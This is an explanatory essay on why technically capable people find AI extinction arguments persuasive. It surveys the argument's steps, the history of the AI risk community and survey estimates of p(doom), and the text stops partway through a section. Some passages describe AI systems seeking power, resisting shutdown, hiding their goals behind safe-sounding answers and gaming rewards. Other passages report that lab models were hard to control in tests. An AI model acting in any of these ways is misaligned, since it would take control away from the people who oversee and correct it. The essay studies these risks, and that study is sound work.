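# Why Many Technically Capable People Find AI Doom Arguments Persuasive: The Sociology of the AI Risk Community

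## What is the AI doom argument, and who came to believe it?

The AI doom argument is that superintelligence would probably cause, or have a serious chance of causing, human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. People who accept the argument regard AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

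Technically capable people disagree about the AI doom argument. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, have warned of the danger, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, has publicly dismissed such fears. Belief in the argument is concentrated in particular circles, especially what observers call the AI risk community. Its members include rationalists (a community around the website LessWrong that tries to improve reasoning), effective altruists (a movement that uses evidence and argument to choose how to do the most good), safety researchers, funders and some AI lab staff. Explanations for this concentration range from the quality of the argument to the careers it supports.

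### The argument in five steps

Versions differ, but most run through the same five claims:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. It may come soon.
3. Its goals may differ from ours.
4. Most goals reward gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, so a system with the wrong goals would have reason to take power from people.
5. Humans could not correct the mistake afterwards.

The estimated risk depends on how confident a reader is in each claim. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these probabilities gave about a 5% chance that all six hold, an estimate Carlsmith raised to more than 10% a year later. Modest differences in confidence can change the result greatly. A reader who gives each of six premises a 90% chance ends at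 53%, while one who gives each 60% ends just below 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and the argument's best-known early advocate, has much less doubt. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) summarises Yudkowsky's position as expecting any superintelligence derived from current methods to be uncontrollable and to end in human extinction.

The case that superintelligence is possible starts from the limits of the brain. A brain must fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while modern computer chips run at around two billion cycles a second. Carlsmith thinks it very likely that artificial systems without these constraints could learn, plan and reason much better than people. Some critics doubt that anyone can build machines powerful enough to disempower humanity. Others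 question whether intelligence is what gave humans their dominance. Carlsmith concedes that a lone, uneducated human would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, which suggests that human dominance owes much to culture and inherited technology.

Predictions that superintelligence will come soon are based on the pace of recent progress, and often on the idea that AI systems will design better AI systems. Critics from the field of AI ethics have called the assumptions about capability "hype" and objected to probabilities of catastrophe that rest on no evidence. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) collects these complaints. AI systems have become far more capable since 2023, which weakens the complaint about hype but not the one about probabilities. Carlsmith notes that the main arguments do not depend on superintelligence arriving by any particular date.

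Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and the research on that problem. Two ideas support the worry that an AI system's goals might not match ours. The first is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a very intelligent system need not be kind. The second is that training can teach a system something other than what its designers intended, as has happened repeatedly with small systems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent whose designers rewarded it for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests.

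Thorstad doubts that such cases are enough to support the argument. A system that cared slightly too much about green tea would be misaligned but harmless, so the argument needs extreme misalignment, and the known examples often involve very simple systems. Language models already have a good grasp of ordinary morality. Thorstad asked one, GPT-4o, to imagine itself as a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A defender of the argument can answer that a system trying to take power would have a strong incentive to give the same reply, and Thorstad acknowledges that hidden goals may be hard to detect.

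The claim about resources and shutdown is called instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed in 2008 that systems with very different final goals would share certain instrumental ones, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and preventing changes to their goals. Bostrom's standard illustration is an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a system would make fewer paperclips if someone switched it off, and more if it controlled more matter and energy, so even without malice it has reason to resist its overseers and convert the Earth into a factory.

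Tarsney (2025) made the idea mathematically precise in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He models an agent that has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and always picks the option with the highest expected utility. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he draws the utility function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. A goal is then convergent, roughly, if the agent is more likely than not to pursue it. Power meets this definition to a degree, because if one option keeps open every outcome that another does and a few more, no utility function can rank it lower. But often each of two options opens some outcomes and closes others, and then it may be impossible to say which gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may predict little, except about agents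 with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That exception matters here because such power is what people worry about with superintelligence.

Thorstad raises a different objection, that writers shift between claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve most goals. A stronger claim is that most agents would pursue power, and the strongest is that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because doing so would conflict with other values. The doom argument needs the strongest claim, and Thorstad thinks its leading defences establish only weaker ones.

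The last step, that humans could not correct the mistake, rests partly on the stakes. Engineers normally make technology safe by trial and error, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that this method fails when one error could mean extinction. An off switch offers limited help. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes a result by Nate Soares and co-workers on agents that maximise utility. An agent that places a low value on shutdown will resist it, while one that places a high value on shutdown has an incentive to make its overseers press the button. Making the agent indifferent to shutdown encourages reckless gambles, because it can fall back on shutdown if they fail. Critics reply that weaker systems would fail first and in smaller ways, that people would respond, and that rival systems and institutions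 would limit what any one system could seize. Carlsmith takes such warning shots and corrective feedback seriously, and the 5% estimate already allows for them.

### From scattered warnings to a community

Warnings about machines taking control long predate any organised group. Alan Turing said in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, took up the theme in a December 1959 lecture to American scientists, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He attacked the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put in. Checkers programs that learned from past games could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener's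 main worry was that machines could act too fast for people to intervene. In that case, he wrote in a passage alignment researchers still quote, people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

The statistician I. J. Good added the idea of an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed every human at such tasks could design a better machine, which could then design a still better one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It raises the danger only in a proviso, saying that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Wiener and Good reached scientists through lectures and journals, but no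 lasting organisation formed around their warnings.

In the 1990s the idea moved online, to a mailing list run by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists who hoped to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. The list drew programmers, economists and philosophers. Max More, one of the group's leaders, wrote in a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress that Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part, as did the economist Robin Hanson and the programmer Hal Finney, an early contributor to Bitcoin. By 1996 the list's members had discussed much of what people debate about AI risk today. They already expected technology to transform the human condition, and most looked forward to it.

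Yudkowsky did too at first. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to build safe advanced AI. Burden and colleagues find no clear date when the institute shifted from building such a system to preventing the harm one might do. Yudkowsky then wrote a long series of essays on probability, bias and clear thinking, which became the core of LessWrong when the site opened in 2009. The programmers and mathematicians who became the rationalists came for the advice on reasoning and found the AI argument there too, written by the same author and using the same tools.

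At about the same time, the argument gained a base in academia. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, where researchers could study human extinction as scholars. The funding was a small part of a gift of more than £70 million from James Martin, and it paid for a few people for three years. According to institute lore, retold in the profile *the misfit prodigy*, the funding resulted from a university dinner at which Bostrom talked to Martin about existential risk. One of the first people hired was Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom knew from the Extropians, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

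### Into the laboratories

Some people who knew the argument well decided to build the technology. Shane Legg, who had written a doctoral thesis entitled *Machine Super Intelligence*, presented the subject to about 50 people at a meeting of transhumanists in London on 31 October 2009. The last slide described a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s (Wood, 2009, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*). A year later Legg co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel and secured Thiel's early backing for the company at an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded, according to the database LittleSis.

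A wider technical public met the argument through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which gathered the ideas of the previous decade. It became an unexpected best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk voiced concern around this time. So did Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, whose support meant more to other AI researchers. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, organised an open letter on making AI robust and beneficial, and many recognised AI researchers signed it. Musk gave $10 million for research.

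One convert was the astronomer Martin Rees, who had earlier placed believers in a coming technological singularity at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared their expectation to the Rapture of Christian prophecy. In 2012 he co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to create Skype. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists the dangers of AI as the centre's main topic.

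The same wave of concern led to OpenAI. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote in the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Within the year Altman, Musk and others had founded OpenAI to develop such intelligence safely. Step 2 of the argument offers people who fear the technology a reason to rush to create it: if superintelligence is coming anyway, it matters who builds it first.

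Effective altruism eventually brought in students who had never read LessWrong but wanted a career that would do good. The movement took shape in Oxford around 2010 and at first concentrated on global poverty. Part of it then adopted longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions because most people who will ever live may not have been born yet. The philosopher Brian Berkey told 34th Street (2026) that, on this view, global poverty becomes "a rounding error" beside human extinction. The change took some years. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* recounts that the charity evaluator began by asking why mainstream computer scientists had shown so little interest in the arguments about AI, then paused its inquiry but kept up with major new material such as Bostrom's book. Later the movement supplied money on a large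 scale, and its advisers told many of the students that AI was the most important problem they could work on.

Working engineers needed the argument in a form they could test. In 2016 Dario Amodei and co-authors from several laboratories published a list of practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, credit that paper with setting the field's early technical agenda. Engineers could work on its problems without having an opinion about superintelligence. Amodei later led research at OpenAI, then left and co-founded Anthropic in 2021 with other former OpenAI staff who wanted more emphasis on safety. By then, three of the world's leading AI companies had founders who had known the doom argument long before it was famous.

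After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the argument spread beyond these circles. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio spoke out, leading AI researchers signed a Center for AI Safety statement calling for more attention to the risk of extinction, and governments set up institutes to test advanced models. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, found the idea in a 2024 Californian bill that aimed to prevent AI from causing mass casualties, and contrasted the bill with an earlier White House document that treated safety as a matter of discrimination, privacy and unreliable systems. Many technical people, including some who had spent their whole careers in machine learning, first heard the doom argument in this period, from newspapers or colleagues.

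Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in a project described by Princeton CITP, call the resulting network an "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing and judging knowledge. Its members do not agree on everything. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewers found more opposition to this view than they had expected.

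### Four kinds of explanation

This history allows four kinds of explanation for why so many technically capable people hold the belief.

The simplest explanation for why many technically capable people find the argument persuasive is that they are responding to good reasons. They examined it, found it sound, and would have rejected it if it had been weaker. If so, people who understand the argument better should generally be more convinced, and good objections should change people's minds.

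A selection effect is a difference between a group and outsiders that comes from who joins, stays or answers a survey, rather than from anyone changing their mind. The Extropians expected radical technological change before most of them had thought about its dangers. Someone who found these expectations absurd probably would not have subscribed to their mailing list, or would soon have left it. So the community could be full of believers even if membership had persuaded no one.

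Influence works in the opposite order, with people joining the community first and coming to believe later. Discussion with friends, respect for senior figures and the discomfort of dissent can all shift a person's view. Some of this influence is deference, which means adopting a belief because trusted people hold it, without assessing the reasons oneself. Deference can be sensible, as most people's trust in physicists is, but ten people who defer to others provide weaker evidence for a belief than ten who reached it independently.

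The remaining possible explanation is self-interest. Believing in AI doom can now bring people a salary, a grant, a reputation or the sense of doing historic work, and a company may gain if people think its product is immensely powerful. Yudkowsky's first readers in 2000 had none of these incentives, so self-interest better explains why the belief lasted and spread than how it began.

These explanations are compatible, and all of them can apply to one person. For example, a mathematics student who likes abstract argument might join a reading group on AI safety, encounter a strong argument, make friends who accept it, and three years later take a job that depends on it. In such a case, it makes more sense to ask how much each explanation contributes than which one is true, but the evidence is hard to interpret. A survey that finds more worry inside the community than outside cannot by itself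 separate selection from influence, because both produce that gap. To separate them, researchers need to know what people thought before they joined.

"Technically capable" describes people with very different expertise. Wiener was a mathematician, Hawking a physicist, Tallinn a programmer and Bostrom a philosopher, and Yudkowsky had no formal training in AI. The steps of the argument also require different knowledge. Someone who trains large models is well placed to judge how fast they are improving and how their goals might go wrong. Instrumental convergence is mostly a matter of decision theory. Whether people could correct a mistake in time depends on computer security, politics and the behaviour of institutions, and most machine learning engineers know no more about these than other educated people do. Hardly anyone is an expert on every step, so two equally capable people can reach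 opposite conclusions because they are guessing about different steps.

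## How unusual is the worry, and among whom is it concentrated?

Most machine-learning researchers who answer surveys give AI some chance of causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment, but few think it likely. Much higher estimates are common among people who work on existential risk, and in the autumn of 2026 several employees of leading AI companies stated theirs publicly. A person's stated probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe is usually called their p(doom). Estimates from well-known figures cover nearly the whole scale. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with LeCun, at effectively zero. People with extreme views attract the most attention, so famous estimates show little about what researchers in general believe.

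### Machine-learning researchers

The best-known figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published the year before at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The survey belongs to a series begun in 2016 by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group with an interest in existential risk. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed in the cause they named and in the time limit.

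| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are so much higher than the medians because nobody can answer below 0%, but a few people give very high probabilities. For example, if nine people answered 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 80%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.2%, the same as for the real group in the first row. The 80% answer would account for more than half of the total. Because a very worried minority raises the mean in this way, the median better describes the typical researcher. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

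Respondents asked about losing control of AI gave a higher median probability of disaster than those asked about AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could end in disaster, so it cannot be the more probable of the two. Naming a specific cause may make a disaster easier to imagine. In a fourth question, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was again 5%, but the mean was lower, at 9%, perhaps because respondents also had to assign probabilities to the good outcomes.

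The way a question is asked has changed other people's estimates much more than those of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower numbers. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, which might reduce the effect on them, but nobody has shown that it does.

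Only 15% of the people whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, so worried researchers could have been overrepresented. The team tried to prevent this by paying $50 and describing the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress. They then used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 nonrespondents. People in industry and highly cited researchers were noticeably less likely to respond, but the academics and industry researchers who responded gave the same median estimate, 5%. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed activists cannot have dominated the sample.

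These checks compared people's jobs and backgrounds, not their opinions, so people who found the whole subject silly could still have declined for that reason. At least one prominent researcher declined for a similar reason. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association, refused to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed the perspective of an "AI-doomer". A few such refusals would hardly change the median, but the available checks cannot rule out thousands of them, which would change it.

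The typical answer barely changed as AI became famous. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports a median of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome in the 2016 survey. In 2022 the question about future AI advances had a median of 5% and a mean of 15.7%, and the figures were almost the same a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its October 2025 *FAQ* still listed the results as coming soon.

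The 2023 answers therefore predate most of the recent progress. Respondents thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers who saw that happen may well rate the risk higher or lower now.

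### A probability, a priority and a chief worry

In June and July 2024, researchers at University College London surveyed AI researchers and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). They argued that asking for a probability of extinction, as AI Impacts had done, treats AI researchers as though they could see the future and hides both their uncertainty and their other concerns. The survey received 4,260 usable responses. Only 3% of researchers named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. When asked about AI as a whole, 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

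O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives. It shows that few researchers think first of the doom argument, but it does not contradict a median p(doom) of 5%. A researcher can think that AI has a one-in-twenty chance of ending humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Grace and colleagues asked the AI Impacts respondents, whose median was that 5%, how much concern various scenarios deserved. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

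Signing the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 is good evidence that a person takes the argument seriously, but poor evidence that they find its conclusion likely. Signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that they included Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living AI scientists. But the statement gives no probability, and someone who thought the chance of extinction was 1% could sign it in good conscience, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average.

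In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers became more supportive of safety work without becoming more pessimistic. The share of respondents who wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI rose from 48% in 2016 to 70% in 2023, while the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both years. However, the survey defined this research broadly, including work on making AI systems easier to interpret as well as on preventing extinction.

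### Specialists and superforecasters

People who study AI may know the technology without being good at prediction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to compare specialists with superforecasters, generalists who have an excellent record on short-range questions. More than 100 people estimated the chance of catastrophes by 2100 from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. They explained their estimates, argued with one another and could then revise their numbers. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning.

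The typical AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the typical superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as much, according to *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a newsletter from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists. The two groups were much closer on less extreme disasters. Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on the forecasting tournament, said in 80,000 Hours' *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters 9%, to any event killing at least a tenth of humanity within a span of a few years.

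The groups disagreed almost as much after debating as before. Karger suggested two opposite explanations. Superforecasters may know too little about the subject, or experts may overrate the danger they study. The tournament results didn't settle which was right. In a later project, 22 people from the two extremes had far more time to understand each other, but they also reached little agreement. This matters for any explanation of AI worry because intelligent, motivated people heard the case at length and remained unconvinced.

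The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May and June 2026 it asked about AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the answers depend strongly on how fast AI improves. If AI remains only a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert gives such a catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. Extinction would count as such a catastrophe, so these experts' probabilities of extinction cannot be higher. They could still give a larger chance to permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone.

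Superforecasters are no longer less worried than experts on every question. LEAP also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance and the median expert 62%. Both groups expected the most common causes to be errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. The 2022 and 2026 questions are too different to measure how far superforecasters have changed their minds about extinction, but their earlier doubts did not rest on a belief that AI is harmless.

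### The public

The public is more hostile to AI than researchers are but thinks it less likely to cause a disaster. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their respondents with British adults surveyed by the Office for National Statistics in 2023. Of the British adults, 28% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 9% of researchers, and 36% thought AI could not improve people's lives at all, against fewer than 1% of researchers. But in LEAP, the public's estimate for the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage was 35%, roughly half that of the experts and superforecasters.

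Disliking AI and accepting the doom argument are different attitudes. The British public's leading concerns were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime, and researchers chose the same three. Support for regulation is also a poor guide to p(doom), since a person may want tighter rules because of privacy, jobs or distrust of large companies without having thought about extinction. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the Pew Research Center compared the public with 1,013 AI experts and found that the experts were more optimistic about the technology but that both groups wanted more regulation.

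### People who work on the risk

Estimates are far higher among people who work on existential risk. In February 2026, 59 people at an invitation-only summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5%, which was the median among machine-learning researchers in 2023, to 95%. The comparison is rough because the summit question covered every cause, not just AI, but few people in that field think any other cause comes close to AI as a threat on this scale.

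The respondents in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were mostly junior AI professionals who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2040. Three-quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. In the AI Impacts survey, which asked a similar question, 38% gave at least a 10% chance.

An interest in the subject is enough to produce much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among an audience at Harvard University, about three times the mean among AI researchers. The audience answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the speakers began. Because the event was about existential risk from AI, those who came had probably already thought about the risk and taken it seriously. The organisers also asked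 them to assume that AI development would continue unimpeded, which would tend to raise the estimates. The results of a survey at such an event depend on who attends, and the same caution applies to the summit.

### Inside the laboratories in autumn 2026

Laboratory staff became much more outspoken in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior colleagues express more fear in private than in the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A third researcher there, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could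 kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported all three statements.

The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists two other people with experience of the laboratories who gave similar or higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, who wrote the 2016 paper on AI accidents with Amodei, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

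In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris saw a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would stop people from living normally within an even shorter period, one year (quoted in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). He included death, enslavement and collateral damage, such as wars or the release of bioweapons.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), the broadest account of opinion inside the companies, appeared two weeks later. It drew on more than two dozen sources who knew of the internal debates at the two firms. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models had been hard or impossible to control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.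 OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The article is strong evidence that some employees at both companies are seriously worried, but it does not show how common the worry is. It gives no percentage for "many employees", and worried staff have more reason than contented ones to talk to a journalist. A model can also be too dangerous to release without being able to end humanity, so the employees' fear may not amount to a high p(doom). No survey has tested Marks's remark about seniority. Industry researchers had the same median as academics in 2023, but most of them are not on the few teams that build the strongest models. Those teams have an advantage over every other group here because they have seen what the unreleased models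 can do.

### What a stated probability measures

Most of these figures are not comparable. Hubinger's estimate covers the death of every human within ten years. Shlegeris's covers a wider set of disasters within one year, Williams's depends on what governments and companies do, and Irving's has no date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same problem in older lists of p(doom) figures: many people give no time frame, some mean extinction and others disempowerment, and everyone makes their own assumptions about progress and how institutions will respond.

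A loose description of the outcome can make experts look far more alarmed. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland in which 272 experts put the chance of "catastrophic harm" from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. LEAP's experts gave AI at most a 1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2030. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in what each group counted as a catastrophe.

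Even one person's estimate can vary. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%. Scribner reports that in August 2026 he said 10–20%, and told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

A single number also doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) explains this with a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, so you might reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at a third. But the die could have anywhere from one to four stars. Lohn argues that with AI catastrophe, most of the faces are hidden. One person who says 25% may have solid evidence on both sides, while another has little more than a hunch.

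Some critics want people to stop giving numbers. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that when the head of alignment science says "10%", the public takes it for an expert measurement, although nobody has observed an extinction by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. This is a good reason not to treat p(doom) as a measurement of the danger. It is a weaker objection to using p(doom) to study belief, because someone who guesses 50% still has very different expectations from someone who guesses 0.1%, even if both guesses are wild.

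### Where concern is concentrated

High estimates of the risk, roughly 25% or more, are concentrated among people who work on existential risk or seek out events about it, and among an unknown share of staff at the leading laboratories. A lower level of concern is common among AI researchers. About half of those who answered a 2023 survey gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and most of them had never thought a great deal about the subject. Superforecasters were the most sceptical group surveyed about extinction, at least in 2022.

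Concern has also begun to spread to technical people with no earlier connection to the field. In the summer of 2026, just after receiving a Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would give up mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he feared that AI could kill everyone. He then founded an institute to bring in other mathematicians. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that he does not share Tsimerman's conviction and until recently worried more about climate change. He joined the institute's advisory panel because he did not know how worried he ought to be and thought the stakes too high to ignore.

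There are therefore two things to explain: why so many researchers outside the AI risk community give extinction a chance of 5% or 10%, and why people inside it so often give 25% or more. Community norms and careers in AI safety cannot explain much of the first, since most of the outside researchers neither share those norms nor work in AI safety. Selection, social influence and self-interest could all play a larger part in the second.

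## Are people persuaded because they know the arguments better?

People who accept the AI doom argument usually say it appeals to technical people because it is a good argument. It is abstract, and someone trained in mathematics or programming can follow it without picturing killer robots. Such people have also watched AI do things they had expected to take decades. On this account, most researchers worry little because they have never looked closely at the question, and those who do look tend to become worried. This explanation requires believers to have spent more time on the subject than sceptics, but not to be cleverer.

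If people are persuaded because they know the arguments better, those who know the arguments should worry more than equally able people who do not. Hearing the arguments should also raise a newcomer's concern, and sceptics who understand them well should be uncommon. Researchers have tested all three predictions, though mostly on small groups of volunteers.

### Two pioneers who changed their minds

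Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to warn people about AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. According to the New Statesman, he had long believed that machine intelligence could not surpass biological intelligence. Neural networks learn when a program repeatedly adjusts their connections to reduce their errors. Hinton had doubted that this method could beat a brain shaped by millions of years of evolution.

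Geoffrey Hinton had "always kind of ignored the existential threat", he recalled in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*. He changed his mind partly because Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which shocked him. He concluded that this might simply be a better form of intelligence than ours.

Hinton later set out the theory behind this conclusion in a lecture at Oxford, which Noema summarised. What a brain has learned depends on the peculiarities of its own cells, so nobody can copy it into another brain, and people have to pass on knowledge slowly, through language. Many identical copies of a digital model can each learn from different material and directly share what they learn, so together they can acquire far more knowledge than any person could.

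Bengio gave a similar reason. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades.

Both men changed their minds about the first two steps of the argument, that superintelligence is possible and that it may come soon. They were as well qualified as anyone to judge those steps, and they were responding to new evidence. Neither had built a career on the risk, so self-interest does not explain the change well. These are the best individual cases for the believers' account. But LeCun had the same expertise, saw the same systems and stayed unworried. People's memories of why they changed their minds are also imprecise. Noema dates Hinton's "epiphany" to the release of GPT-4, while Hinton himself named PaLM.

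If seeing progress firsthand had affected most researchers this way, their estimates should have risen after ChatGPT came out, but they barely moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues. The much larger advances since then may have had more effect.

### Do the people who know more worry more?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey in which Severin Field looked for a link between knowledge and concern. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI from 1 to 5.

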